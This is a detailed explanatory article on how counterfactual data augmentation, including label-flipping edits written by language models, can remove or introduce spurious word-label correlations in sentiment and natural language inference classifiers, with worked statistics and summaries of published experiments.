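# New spurious artifacts introduced by generated counterfactual text

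## Why language models write label-flipping training examples

Counterfactual data augmentation changes a text classifier's training data to stop the classifier from relying on misleading cues. An editor takes a text with a known label, rewrites just enough of it to make a different label correct, and adds the rewritten copy to the training set alongside the original. The editors were paid workers at first and are now often large language models. Editors tend to repeat certain changes, such as adding "not" to make a sentence negative, and a classifier can learn these patterns instead of what its developers wanted it to learn. Researchers call a pattern an artifact if it correlates with the label and comes from the way people or programs made the data.

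### How a classifier comes to use a shortcut

A text classifier gives each text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review. Developers train it on labelled examples, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The intended feature is the property the label ought to record, such as the reviewer's opinion. But training favours any pattern that predicts the label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) pointed out in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* that the standard theory of statistical learning has no concept that distinguishes a spurious association from a genuine one.

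Their example came from reviews on the film website IMDb. They trained a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word, and "horror" was among its strongest signs of a negative review, while "romantic" counted as positive. Both words name a genre. Horror films in that collection tend to get worse reviews, so the word helps with prediction, but plenty of people praise horror films. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. "Shortcut" can also mean the cue itself, here "horror", which predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. To expose a shortcut, researchers use an out-of-distribution test, which uses data collected in a different way or place. Reviews of kitchen appliances are one possibility,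 since appliances have no genre.

In *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) used a toy model to explain why a classifier might rely on "horror" when the same review also states an opinion. In the model, a label *y* depends on one feature, *x*₁. A second feature, *x*₂, has no effect on *y* but shares a common cause with *x*₁. A linear regression that sees *x*₁ exactly gives *x*₂ a weight of zero. If the regression sees only a noisy version of *x*₁, it gives *x*₂ a nonzero weight, which grows in size with the noise, because *x*₂ carries information about the part of *x*₁ that the noise hides. Words in a review are not noisy in this sense, but the researchers argue that a network trained on a limited sample represents opinion imperfectly, which has much the same effect. They call this argument speculative, and a film review is much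 more complex than a model with two variables.

Much of the research concerns a second task, natural language inference (NLI). The classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, which is labeled neutral. The two standard datasets are SNLI and MNLI. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built SNLI by showing about 2,500 crowdworkers the captions of photographs and asking for one hypothesis per label. In their instructions, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". SNLI contains 570,152 sentence pairs.

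MNLI has 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres, among them government reports, fiction and telephone calls. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, put only five of the genres into the training set, so that half of the test data (the "mismatched" half) comes from unfamiliar sources. This is a mild out-of-distribution test, and a strong classifier of the time scored 72.3% on the familiar genres and 72.1% on the unfamiliar ones. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses in both halves under much the same instructions, so a model that relies on a shortcut created by the workers' habits can still score well on the unfamiliar genres.

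Writers often make a caption false by denying the true one, because it is easy. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted 1,784 SNLI training hypotheses that contain "nobody is", all labeled as contradictions. A small classifier given only hypotheses, without their premises, was right 61.6% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing.

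A correlation in the data does not prove that a trained classifier uses it. To test whether it does, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had the language model GPT-4o remove a suspected cue from a text while keeping the correct label, then measured how far the classifier's prediction moved. BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used pretrained networks, were trained for NLI on MNLI. BERT depended on nine of the ten cues, including negation in the hypothesis and words that the two sentences share, and RoBERTa on six. Neither used the tenth, although it raised the odds of its label about tenfold in the data. On film reviews, BERT used none of the 13 cues that the researchers could test. But those were opinion words, which a sentiment classifier should use, so words like "horror" remain untested.

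### Counterfactual pairs and the arithmetic of balance

A counterfactual pair consists of an original text and a copy edited just enough to change the correct label. *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* (Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues, 2024) gives a sentiment pair in which a language model wrote the copy. The original reviewer calls a film "terrible" and "pure trash" and is "still screwed up from it" 17 years later. In the copy, the film is "amazing" and "a hidden gem", the reviewer is "still enlightened from it", and the rest of the text is unchanged.

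*A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a human-edited NLI example. The original premise, "A child is creating sculptures", contradicts the hypothesis, "A child is painting on canvas". The editor changed only the premise, to "A child is making something". The label becomes neutral because the child might be making a painting.

Pairs like these counteract a shortcut by balancing the labels that appear with it. Suppose 100 training reviews contain "horror", 90 of them negative and 10 positive. An editor changes each review to flip its label but keeps the word, which produces 90 positive copies and 10 negative ones. The augmented set, meaning the originals together with their edited copies, has 200 reviews with "horror", 100 of each label. The negative share has fallen from 90% to 50%, so the word alone no longer predicts the label.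 This holds for any starting share, because if a fraction *p* of the originals is negative, then 1 − *p* of the copies is negative, and the average is one half.

The same calculation applies to every word that the editors leave in place, so nobody needs to know in advance that "horror" is a problem. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton found that the edits removed the predictive value of even ordinary words such as "has" and "script". The effect depends on how many reviews get an edited copy. If only ten of the hundred reviews get one, nine of them negative, the negative share falls to about 83% and most of the correlation remains.

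### From paid editors to prompted models

Kaushik and colleagues recruited their editors on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded the longest fifth of the IMDb reviews to keep the work manageable and drew 2,500 from the rest, half positive and half negative. They gave two workers each review and its new label, and told them to make only a few, necessary changes that kept the text coherent and made the new label accurate. Over four weeks, the researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%. They kept one randomly chosen revision per review. Sixty reviews had no acceptable revision, which left 2,440 pairs.

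The NLI dataset started from 2,500 SNLI pairs. In separate tasks, workers rewrote the hypothesis or the premise while keeping the other fixed, producing one version for each of the other two labels. Three other workers then checked every new pair, and about 9% of the data was discarded.

Classifiers trained only on the originals did worse on the revised texts, and those trained only on the revised texts did worse on the originals. Training on both largely closed the gap, and the benefit mostly carried over to other sources. BERT trained on 1,700 originals and their revised copies scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, against 80.0% for BERT trained on 3,400 originals. ELMo, an older network, scored slightly lower on the same test when trained with the revised copies.

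Paying people to write flipped copies was expensive. Workers earned $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check, and the whole study cost $10,778.14. Wang, Qiu and colleagues estimated that a single edit with its check took four to five minutes and cost about $0.80. At that rate, one flipped copy for each of SNLI's 550,152 training pairs would cost roughly $440,000. A language model does the same job for far less, which is the main reason such models now write the copies. A model used this way is called the generator.

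Early prompts for generators spelled the task out. Nguyen and colleagues had theirs list the words that determine the label, find replacements, and put the replacements into the text. Román Jaimes's system of December 2025 leaves more to the model:

1. The program picks SNLI pairs whose hypotheses contain one of 20 suspicious two-word phrases and sets a target label. Entailment and contradiction swap places, and neutral pairs go half to each.
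2. The generator, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, receives the premise, the hypothesis and the target label. The prompt tells it to change as few words of the premise as possible and to leave the hypothesis alone. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", it turned an entailment into a contradiction by having two boys jump on a trampoline "inside".
3. Two judge models, gpt-5-mini again and Google's gemini-2.5-flash, check that the edit is small and natural and that the new label is right. Both must approve, or the program discards the copy.
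4. The copies join the training data. Each round of training used 14,631 originals, their 14,631 copies and 29,262 other SNLI pairs drawn afresh.

Pairing makes the labels for the suspicious phrase more balanced because the phrase is in the hypothesis, which stays unchanged. In the validation pairs, the share of "nobody is" examples labelled contradiction fell from 100% to 50%. The share of pairs in which the classifier got both members right rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while accuracy on ordinary SNLI data fell by one point. However, gpt-5-mini wrote the copies in both the training data and that test, so part of the gain could come from the classifier learning how gpt-5-mini edits.

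Step 3 is important because a copy with the wrong label trains the classifier on an error. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to label texts edited by five open generators, and compared their answers with those of 15 judge models. The most reliable judges came from a different model family than the generator and had no extra training on the dataset. Even the best judge's count of flipped labels differed from the human count by 22.78% on average. By the human count, between 42% and 73% of the sentiment edits had changed the label, depending on the generator and the prompt. Those generators date from 2024 and had 7 to 70 billion parameters; current ones probably fail less often. Requiring both judges to agree, as Román Jaimes does, also helps because at least one of them is independent of the generator.

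Some newer systems send a failed edit back for another try. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) describes a loop that gives the generator feedback and stops once a trained classifier changes its prediction. But a changed prediction doesn't guarantee that the correct label has changed. If the classifier already relies on a shortcut, merely adding the shortcut word might be enough to change its prediction.

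Their copies, written by the small open model OLMo2-7B, nevertheless raised accuracy on IMDb from 77.93% to as much as 93.07%, about the same as the 92.73% reached with human edits. The gain was smaller on SNLI with edited hypotheses, where the best version of the loop raised accuracy from 40.87% without copies to 44.13%, compared with 58.40% for human edits. Nguyen and colleagues had earlier found that copies from each of six generators, including GPT-4, lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs from 71.85% to 63.50% or less, while human edits raised it to 76.65%. Wrong labels may explain much of that drop, but so may artifacts, and these accuracy figures are not enough to separate the two causes.

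### The assumption behind the method

This method assumes that the edit changes the intended feature and nothing else that correlates with the label. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues pictured the editor as simulating the review that would have existed if the writer had held the opposite opinion and all else had stayed the same. That is easy to arrange in a toy model, but in a real text someone has to choose new words to express the new opinion. Two workers who revised the same IMDb review overlapped in only about a quarter of the positions they changed, so even an instruction to change as little as possible leaves much to the editor's taste and habit. Ravuru and Srivastava concede that GPT-4o has the same limit, since its edits can remove a chosen pattern but cannot hold every other property of the text fixed.

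The assumption fails in two main ways. One is through direction cues, which are regularities that depend on which label the edit aims at. When human editors rewrote SNLI hypotheses as contradictions in 2019, "no" was among the ten words they inserted most often. It was not in the top ten for edits aimed at entailment or neutral. The balancing sum doesn't correct for such a word, because the editors inserted it on only one side.

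A source cue is any sign that the generator wrote the text, whatever the label. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, crowdworkers who flipped film reviews made changes amounting to 14% of the original's length. Changes by Llama 2 70B, a large open model from Meta, amounted to 137%, and its prose was smoother by a standard measure of fluency. A classifier that can recognise such prose can still use "horror" to predict the label, because the word goes with a negative label 90% of the time in the original reviews and a positive label 90% of the time in the copies. The two rates balance to 50% only if the classifier can't tell the groups apart. The problem is worse under one-sided augmentation, where developers add copies for one label only, because the smooth prose then predicts that label by itself.

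## How editing ties a word to the new label

If an editor adds "not" mainly when turning texts negative, "not" starts to predict the negative label, even if it predicted nothing in the original texts. In 2021, Matt Gardner and colleagues published a statistical account of how words come to predict labels, and when editing weakens these correlations or creates new ones. Their account starts from a strict standard for a clean dataset.

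### A balanced source and a biased writer

Under this standard, no single word should give any information about the label on its own. Texts containing "amazing" should be positive half the time and negative half the time. In NLI, which has three labels, each label should apply to a third of the hypotheses that contain a given word. Gardner and colleagues call this kind of task a competency problem. They reason that context can reverse the effect of any word, through negation, metaphor or sarcasm, so a classifier that predicts from "amazing" alone skips the part of the task that requires understanding language.

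Real datasets fall short of the standard, and Gardner and colleagues model the shortfall as rejection sampling. Imagine a writer who draws texts from a perfectly balanced source but throws some away. If a text contains a certain word and has the label that the writer doesn't associate with it, the writer discards it with probability *r*. Say 100 of the drawn texts contain the word, 50 with each label. All 50 with the favoured label survive, but only 50(1 − *r*) of the others do. Among the survivors that contain the word *x*, the share with the favoured label *y* is

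*p*(*y* | *x*) = 50 / (50 + 50(1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*).

If *r* is 0, the share is one half. If *r* is 1, the word appears with one label only. In the earlier example, 90% of the reviews containing "horror" are negative, which corresponds to an *r* of 8/9. The rejected texts stand for those that never occur to writers, such as an entailed hypothesis that begins with "nobody".

Collecting more data doesn't help, because a larger sample brings the observed share closer to 1/(2 − *r*), not to one half. Recruiting more writers helps only where their habits differ. Different word preferences can cancel out, but a habit the writers share stays in the data.

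Language models may well share habits with crowdworkers. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a BERT classifier trained on SNLI's human-written hypotheses, without their premises, scored 0.72 on other SNLI hypotheses and 0.88 on hypotheses written by GPT-4. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) trained the older GPT-2 to write SNLI-style pairs. Filtering out pairs with features that predicted the label removed about 85% of the output. They warn that adding such text to the training data unfiltered would strengthen the correlations. In both studies the models wrote new text rather than editing existing examples, so the figures describe generated text in general, not label-flipping edits.

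### Measuring the tie

To find words that lean towards a label, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test for proportions. Suppose *n* texts contain the word, and a share *p̂* of them has the label in question. With *p*₀ as the share expected without any bias (1/2 for two labels, 1/3 for three), the statistic is

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*).

The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, so a *z* of 2 means the observed deviation is twice that size. With two labels, the formula reduces to the difference between the two counts divided by √*n*. A word that occurs in 60 negative and 40 positive texts has a *z* of 20/10, or 2.

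The statistic grows with the amount of data even when the bias stays the same. An *r* of 0.1 gives a share of 52.6%, which is hard to notice. Its expected *z* is about 0.5 in 100 texts, well within chance, but 5.3 in 10,000 texts. Gardner and colleagues tested some 28,000 words in SNLI and tightened the significance level to account for the number of tests, which puts the cutoff at about 5. Many of the words that exceeded the cutoff were common ones with a slight bias toward one label. "For" and "to" had the highest scores for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest for entailment. Far fewer words exceeded the cutoff in a random 24% of the same data, as the formula predicts.

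A slight association between a word and a label in the data could be too weak for a classifier to learn. To check, the researchers gave single words on their own to ALBERT, a pretrained network fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* and the 50 with the lowest. ALBERT's average probability for the label was higher for the high-*z* words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, the gap for entailment in another network was only 2.2 points. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural and that a network may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

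### Is "amazing" a spurious word?

Taken literally, the standard makes "amazing" an artifact in sentiment analysis, since reviews that contain it are mostly positive. Many researchers find this hard to accept. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, imagines reviewers who like pizza and write "the pizza was amazing", so that both words correlate with positive reviews. Other reviewers might dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "amazing" with "greasy" also flips the label, while replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't. Eisenstein would worry only about words like "pizza", which correlate with the label even though replacing them doesn't change it.

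Eisenstein also works out what it would take to satisfy the standard, using a toy grammar whose sentences consist of a subject, a verb phrase such as "was" or "wasn't", and an adjective. Subjects must be unrelated to opinions, which seems reasonable. But negation must also occur in exactly half of the positive sentences and exactly half of the negative ones, so reviewers would have to write "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was great". Ordinary collections of reviews don't meet this condition, and nobody would call them biased for that reason.

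Gardner and colleagues argue that how strongly a word correlates with a label depends on how often its context reverses its meaning, which can vary between datasets. A classifier that relies on "amazing" to predict a positive label works only when negation and sarcasm are rare. The researchers accept, however, that some near-perfect correlations are facts of grammar. In a related task, where a program decides which word a prepositional phrase belongs to, a phrase with "of" almost never attaches to the verb "have".

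Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words leaves some shortcuts in place and also removes information a classifier should learn. In their example training set of four texts, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so single words are balanced. A classifier can still memorise the pairs, and will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words as well would remove that shortcut, but longer phrases raise the same problem, and once every combination is balanced there is nothing left to learn. They also think that readers need default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift, and that a classifier should be able to learn them.

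The word "not" is a harder case than "pizza" or "amazing". *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates two properties of a word. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label changes when the word is replaced with another that fits. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label produces the label in question. A director's name scores low on both. "Not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, because a reader needs it to judge "The differential will not grow", but the word alone does not determine the label. An ideal classifier should therefore still react to "not", but it should not predict the negative label whenever the word appears.

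These critics are right that a high *z* does not by itself show a fault in the data, and someone who knows the task has to judge whether the lean is legitimate. This is easier in NLI, because the label describes a relation between two sentences and no word in the hypothesis should settle it alone. Wu and colleagues later used the statistic for NLI and limited it to features they considered unrelated to the task, but these still included every word and two-word phrase. With edited data, one can also check whether the editing changed a word's lean by comparing the word's *z* in the originals with its *z* in the augmented set. This comparison does not require deciding first whether a word like "amazing" is spurious.

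### What the proposition on edits covers

Gardner and colleagues extend their model to local edits, meaning small changes to existing texts. An editor picks a text at random from a biased dataset, changes it, records the label that is now correct, and puts the result into a new dataset. Two quantities describe what happens to a given word, and both refer to the edited texts that contain it:

- *e* is the share into which the editor inserted the word. The rest inherited it from the original.
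- *s*, the edit sensitivity, is the share whose label differs from the original's.

Assuming that the words, the edits and the label changes are all independent of one another, the share of edited texts with the word that have the originally favoured label is

[1 − *r*(*s* − *es* + *e*/2)] / (2 − *r*).

The proposition states that this equals one half in exactly three cases. In the first, *r* is 0 and the originals were never biased. In the second, *e* is 1, so no edited text has inherited the word. The editor would have to delete the word wherever it occurs and insert it wherever it is missing, for every word, which would produce nonsense. The third case is an *s* of one half: the edits change the label half the time. Only this last route is practical, and Gardner and colleagues advise editors to aim for it and to keep the choice of words unrelated to whether the label changes. (The first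 published version gave a different condition, (1 + *e*)/*s* = 2. The authors corrected it after Sarthak Jain found an error in the proof, but the practical target of one half survived.)

The proposition covers only the edited copies, but counterfactual augmentation normally trains on the originals too. If an editor flips the label of every "horror" review and leaves the word in place, *s* is 1 and *e* is 0, and the formula gives the copies a negative share of 10%. The originals are 90% negative, so the augmented set is balanced. If the editor instead flips only half the labels, as the advice suggests, the copies are balanced, but the augmented set is 70% negative. An edit sensitivity of one half is therefore the right target only when the edits are used without their originals.

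Two sets of human edits that Gardner and others published in 2020 fit the formula. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, the edits to the questions sometimes changed the answer and sometimes didn't, with a median edit sensitivity of 0.43. Many words in the original questions were associated with "yes", but almost none in the edited questions were detectably associated with either answer. In the IMDb reviews, where every edit flipped the label, the probability of a label given a word deviated from one half about as much in the edited copies as in the originals.

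*Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time* (Plyler, Green and Chi, 2022) analyses the augmented set directly. The beer reviews it studies discuss several qualities, but the label records only one, such as smell. A program picks out the words about smell, and a language model replaces them with words that fit the opposite label, leaving everything else unchanged. "It tastes terrific" then appears once with each label, so it predicts neither. Some of the old bias remains if the program picks the wrong passage in some of the texts. If it did so in 20% of them, a taste phrase that had a positive label in 90% of its occurrences would still have one in 58%.

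The analysis can even favour clumsy writing. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Plyler and Chi, 2025) considers a generator that is meant to change what a beer review says about smell but overwrites the taste sentence instead, producing "This beer smells great. It smells terrible." The copy contradicts itself, but it does less damage than reversing the taste would, because it still contains smell words that match the new label. Both analyses divide a review into the text that should determine the label and the text that should not, and measure how well each part predicts the label. Neither includes a term for the generator's habits, such as a word it tends to add when writing for one label.

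### A new bias from balanced originals

Suppose a training set has 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, and "not" occurs in 50 of each. The word is balanced, with a *z* of 0. A generator then writes a label-flipped copy of every review. Among the texts that don't already contain "not", it inserts the word into 200 that it makes negative and 50 that it makes positive. It never deletes a "not".

| Texts containing "not" | Negative | Positive | Negative share |
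|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Copies that inherited it | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Copies into which the generator inserted it | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| Augmented set | 300 | 150 | 67% |

The *z* in the augmented set is (300 − 150)/√450, or about 7.1. In the copies alone, 250 of the 350 texts with "not" (71%) are negative. According to the proposition, that share should have been 50%, because the originals were unbiased and *r* was 0.

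The example breaks the assumption that the choice of edit is independent of the label. The derivation treats the texts that receive "not" as a random draw from those that lacked it, half of which were positive and half negative. In the example, 200 of the 250 texts that received "not" came from positive reviews, because the generator was turning those negative. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that people's edits to language can't realistically meet the paper's independence conditions, and that it is easy to devise edits that would bias unbiased data.

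A generator that flips labels is likely to break this assumption, because it writes text to suit the target label. Plyler, Green and Chi train two language models, one for each target label, so their edits depend on the label by design. A toy model in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) represents an edit as a shift in a text's features, in opposite directions for the two labels. The shift applies to spurious features as well as genuine ones.

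With ten times as many reviews edited the same way, the negative share stays at 67% and *z* rises to 22. If the generator instead inserted "not" into 125 texts in each direction, keeping the total number of insertions the same, *z* would be 0. Deletions can increase the imbalance. If the generator also removed "not" from the 50 negative reviews that contain it while making them positive, the negative share would be 75% and *z* would be 10.

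A word can have a high *z* and still be only a weak cue for a classifier. Among the 2,000 texts of the augmented set, a rule that labels every text with "not" negative and every other text positive is right 57.5% of the time, which makes "not" a weak cue next to "terrible" or "wonderful". But a classifier adds up many weak cues, and a generator may introduce dozens of them. In the original reviews, "not" didn't favor either label, so the editing created the entire association, regardless of whether "not" is a legitimate clue in reviews at large.

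### One-sided and two-sided augmentation

The inserted "not" is a direction cue. A generator also leaves source cues, such as a stock phrase it uses in most of its texts. How much these matter depends on whether developers add copies for one label or both.

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, used a real dataset in which crowdworkers edited sexist statements to make them non-sexist, but not the reverse. Half of the training data consisted of sexist originals, a quarter of non-sexist originals and a quarter of edited copies. In such a set, any sign of editing predicts "non-sexist" with certainty, and two-thirds of the unedited texts are sexist.

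Now suppose that a language model had written the copies, and that some stock phrase occurs in 60% of its texts but only 10% of the originals. In 1,000 texts with the same mix, 50 sexist texts and 175 non-sexist ones (25 originals and 150 copies) would contain the phrase. Of the texts with the phrase, 78% would be non-sexist, giving a *z* of 8.3, although the phrase has nothing to do with sexism. Any other feature that is more common in the model's writing than in the originals would also predict the non-sexist label, while features that are rarer in its writing, such as typing errors, would predict the sexist label. A classifier that learned these cues could label a sexist post non-sexist because it was smoothly written.

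When copies are made in both directions, the phrase no longer predicts the label on its own. If each label has 250 originals and 250 copies, for example, 175 texts of each label contain the phrase. Sen and colleagues' other two datasets, also edited by people, are nearly balanced in this way. The sentiment dataset has 851 positive and 856 negative copies, and the hate speech dataset has 5,096 hateful and 5,852 non-hateful ones.

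The sexism classifier improved on data from a different source even though its edited training examples were one-sided. BERT trained with the edited copies had a macro F1 (the average of the two labels' results, with a maximum of 1) of 0.66, against 0.56 for BERT trained on the same number of originals. But crowdworkers making small changes probably leave fewer traces than a language model that rewrites half the text, so this is only weak evidence about one-sided data from a generator.

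Making copies in both directions keeps a generator's habit from predicting the label only if the habit is equally common in each direction and similar numbers of copies reach the training set. Quality checks can make those numbers unequal. Suppose a generator writes 500 copies in each direction, and the checks reject 150 of those aimed at negative and 300 of those aimed at positive. Then 350 of the remaining 550 copies, or 64%, are negative, and any trace of the generator predicts that label again. Developers can restore the balance by discarding surplus copies. This would not help with the "not" in the worked example, where both directions already had 500 copies.

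## Negation, word overlap and other repeated edits

Crowdworkers have shown a habit similar to that of the previous section's hypothetical generator, which added "not" mainly to negative texts. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Nitish Joshi and He He analysed the edited SNLI pairs that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had collected, and human edits to BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. The workers kept making the same few kinds of change. Joshi and He argue that this repetition strengthens existing shortcuts and stops classifiers from learning the parts of the task that workers seldom edited.

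### How partial edits hide an intended feature

In one of their examples, a premise about a lady whose two children are eating a pizza entails the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something". An editor who changes "eating" to "drinking" creates a contradiction. All the other words in the hypothesis now appear once with each label, so a classifier trained on this pair can learn to use only the verb. It would then miss the contradiction in "The three children near the lady are eating something", where the number is wrong.

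Joshi and He make the point precise with a linear model. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each text is a list of numbers in two groups. The first group, *x*ᵣ, holds the intended features, which they call robust because their relation to the label is the same in training and testing. The second, *x*ₛ, holds the shortcuts, which they call spurious, and whose relation to the label can change. Both groups follow normal distributions whose means switch sign with the label:

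*x*ᵣ | *y* ~ N(*y*μᵣ, σᵣ²*I*) and *x*ₛ | *y* ~ N(*y*μₛ, σₛ²*I*).

A least-squares regression with unlimited training data gives weight to both groups, because both predict *y*. The ideal model, which Joshi and He call invariant, gives weight only to *x*ᵣ.

An edit adds a vector to the text, *z* = [*yz*ᵣ, *yz*ₛ], whose direction depends on the original label *y*. The best edit leaves the shortcuts unchanged (*z*ₛ = 0) and sets *z*ᵣ to −2μᵣ, which moves the average positive text to the average negative one. Each shortcut value then occurs equally often with both labels, so a regression on the originals and their edited copies gives the shortcuts no weight and recovers the invariant model exactly. The same balancing neutralised "horror" in the film reviews.

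The result depends on the edit changing every intended feature. Suppose there are two sets of intended features, *x*ᵣ₁ and *x*ᵣ₂, and the editor changes only *x*ᵣ₁. In each copy the label flips while *x*ᵣ₂ stays the same, just as *x*ₛ does. The correlation between *x*ᵣ₂ and the label also drops to zero, so the regression ignores *x*ᵣ₂. An intended feature that the editor didn't change is therefore indistinguishable from a shortcut in the augmented set.

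Partial editing thus removes the shortcuts at the price of some intended features. The paper's Proposition 1 compares the result with no augmentation at all. It assumes that all variances are 1, that μᵣ and μₛ have length 1, and that the shortcuts are pure noise in the test data. The error is the average squared difference between a model's output and the invariant model's output. Write *a* for ‖μᵣ₁‖², the share of the intended signal that the edits reach. The proposition states that the model trained on partial edits has a larger error than the model trained without them if

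*a* < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.767.

In words, edits that reach less than about three-quarters of the intended signal do more harm than good.

However, the published proof mistakenly omits the correlation between *x*ᵣ₁ and *x*ᵣ₂ in the test data, which exists because both depend on *y*. With that term restored, the error after partial editing is (1 − *a*)/(2(1 + *a*)), compared with 1/6 without augmentation, and the threshold becomes one half. If the edits reach a quarter of the signal, the error is 0.30, compared with 0.17 without augmentation. The qualitative conclusion still holds, but the edits need to reach less of the signal before they start to help. Neither threshold applies to real text, where there is no obvious way to measure *a* and classifiers are not linear regressions.

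### Training on one type of edit

To look for the same effect in practice, Joshi and He sorted the human edits into types. They took the sorting rules from *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021), a generator built by training GPT-2 on pairs of similar sentences. The SNLI counts below include the originals and their edited copies.

| Edit type | What changes | Example | SNLI texts |
|---|---|---|---|
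| Negation | A negation word | "is fetching" → "is not fetching" | 200 |
| Quantifier | A number or amount | "many children" → "three children" | 344 |
| Lexical | A few words, keeping the part of speech | "swimming" → "running" | 1,568 |
| Insert | Only additions | "the man" → "the tall man" | 1,462 |
| Delete | Only removals | "the lazy person" → "the person" | 562 |
| Resemantic | A short phrase | "saw" → "had just met" | 2,760 |

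Only the lexical, insert and resemantic types had enough SNLI examples for training. For each of these, Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on 700 original examples and 700 copies edited in that way. They also trained a baseline classifier on 1,400 unedited SNLI examples. Each test set contained pairs from a single edit type, and a test is "aligned" if that type matches the training edits and "unaligned" otherwise. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

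| Training data | Lexical | Insert | Resemantic | Quantifier | Negation | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Resemantic edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on lexical edits or on insertions raised accuracy on the same edit type by more than four points, but lowered it on most other types. The largest drop came from training on insertions and testing on negation, where accuracy fell from 69.3% with unedited data to 55.0%. Training on resemantic edits lowered accuracy less, and beat the unedited baseline on three types. Joshi and He suggest that resemantic edits, which can replace any phrase, are a broad category that includes many of the other changes.

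The negation test set has only 80 texts, so the 14-point loss amounts to about 11 of them. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with different random samples of SNLI, the gap shrank to nine points (57.8% against 66.8%). It disappeared with a larger training set of 7,000 examples, a tenth of them edited copies, where insertion training and the baseline both scored 77.3% on negation. The loss therefore seems to occur when one kind of edit makes up a large part of the training data, as in the main experiment, where it made up half.

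The BoolQ results are also milder. Joshi and He put 683 human-edited examples of one type into a training set of 9,427. Negation edits raised accuracy on negation from 62.6% to 72.9% but lowered it by two to three points on lexical and resemantic edits. Lexical edits improved accuracy on all five types tested. A classifier can evidently learn something about features that a narrow set of edits leaves out, which the linear model does not allow.

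Real augmented sets mix several types of edit, and this variety helps. Starting with insertions alone, Joshi and He added one type at a time while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. Accuracy on MNLI, their out-of-distribution test, rose with the number of types. Collecting more human edits was less useful. Edited data beat the same amount of ordinary SNLI data only below about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, ordinary data did better, probably because new edits tend to repeat old ones and so add less variety than new SNLI examples. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with the edited data and 59.7% without it, but RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with it and 73.8% without.

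Huang, Liu and Bowman had reached a similar result with human edits in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020). Adding edited pairs to the originals improved accuracy on other datasets, but so did adding a similar amount of unedited data. The improvement was associated with a greater variety of word sequences in the training set. The edited pairs sometimes made classifiers less robust on difficult examples.

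### Negation and word overlap as stronger clues

Joshi and He also examined shortcuts that SNLI already had. They selected the examples whose hypotheses contain "no", "not" or "n't". Contradiction was the most common label among the originals, as one would expect given that crowdworkers often negated the caption to write a contradiction. Its share was even larger in the edited data. Negation edits account for only about 3% of the SNLI texts in the counts of edit types, so even a rare type of edit can shift the label balance of the words it introduces.

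The increase must come from the rewritten hypotheses. When workers edited the premise instead, each unchanged hypothesis containing "not" appeared equally often with each of the three labels.

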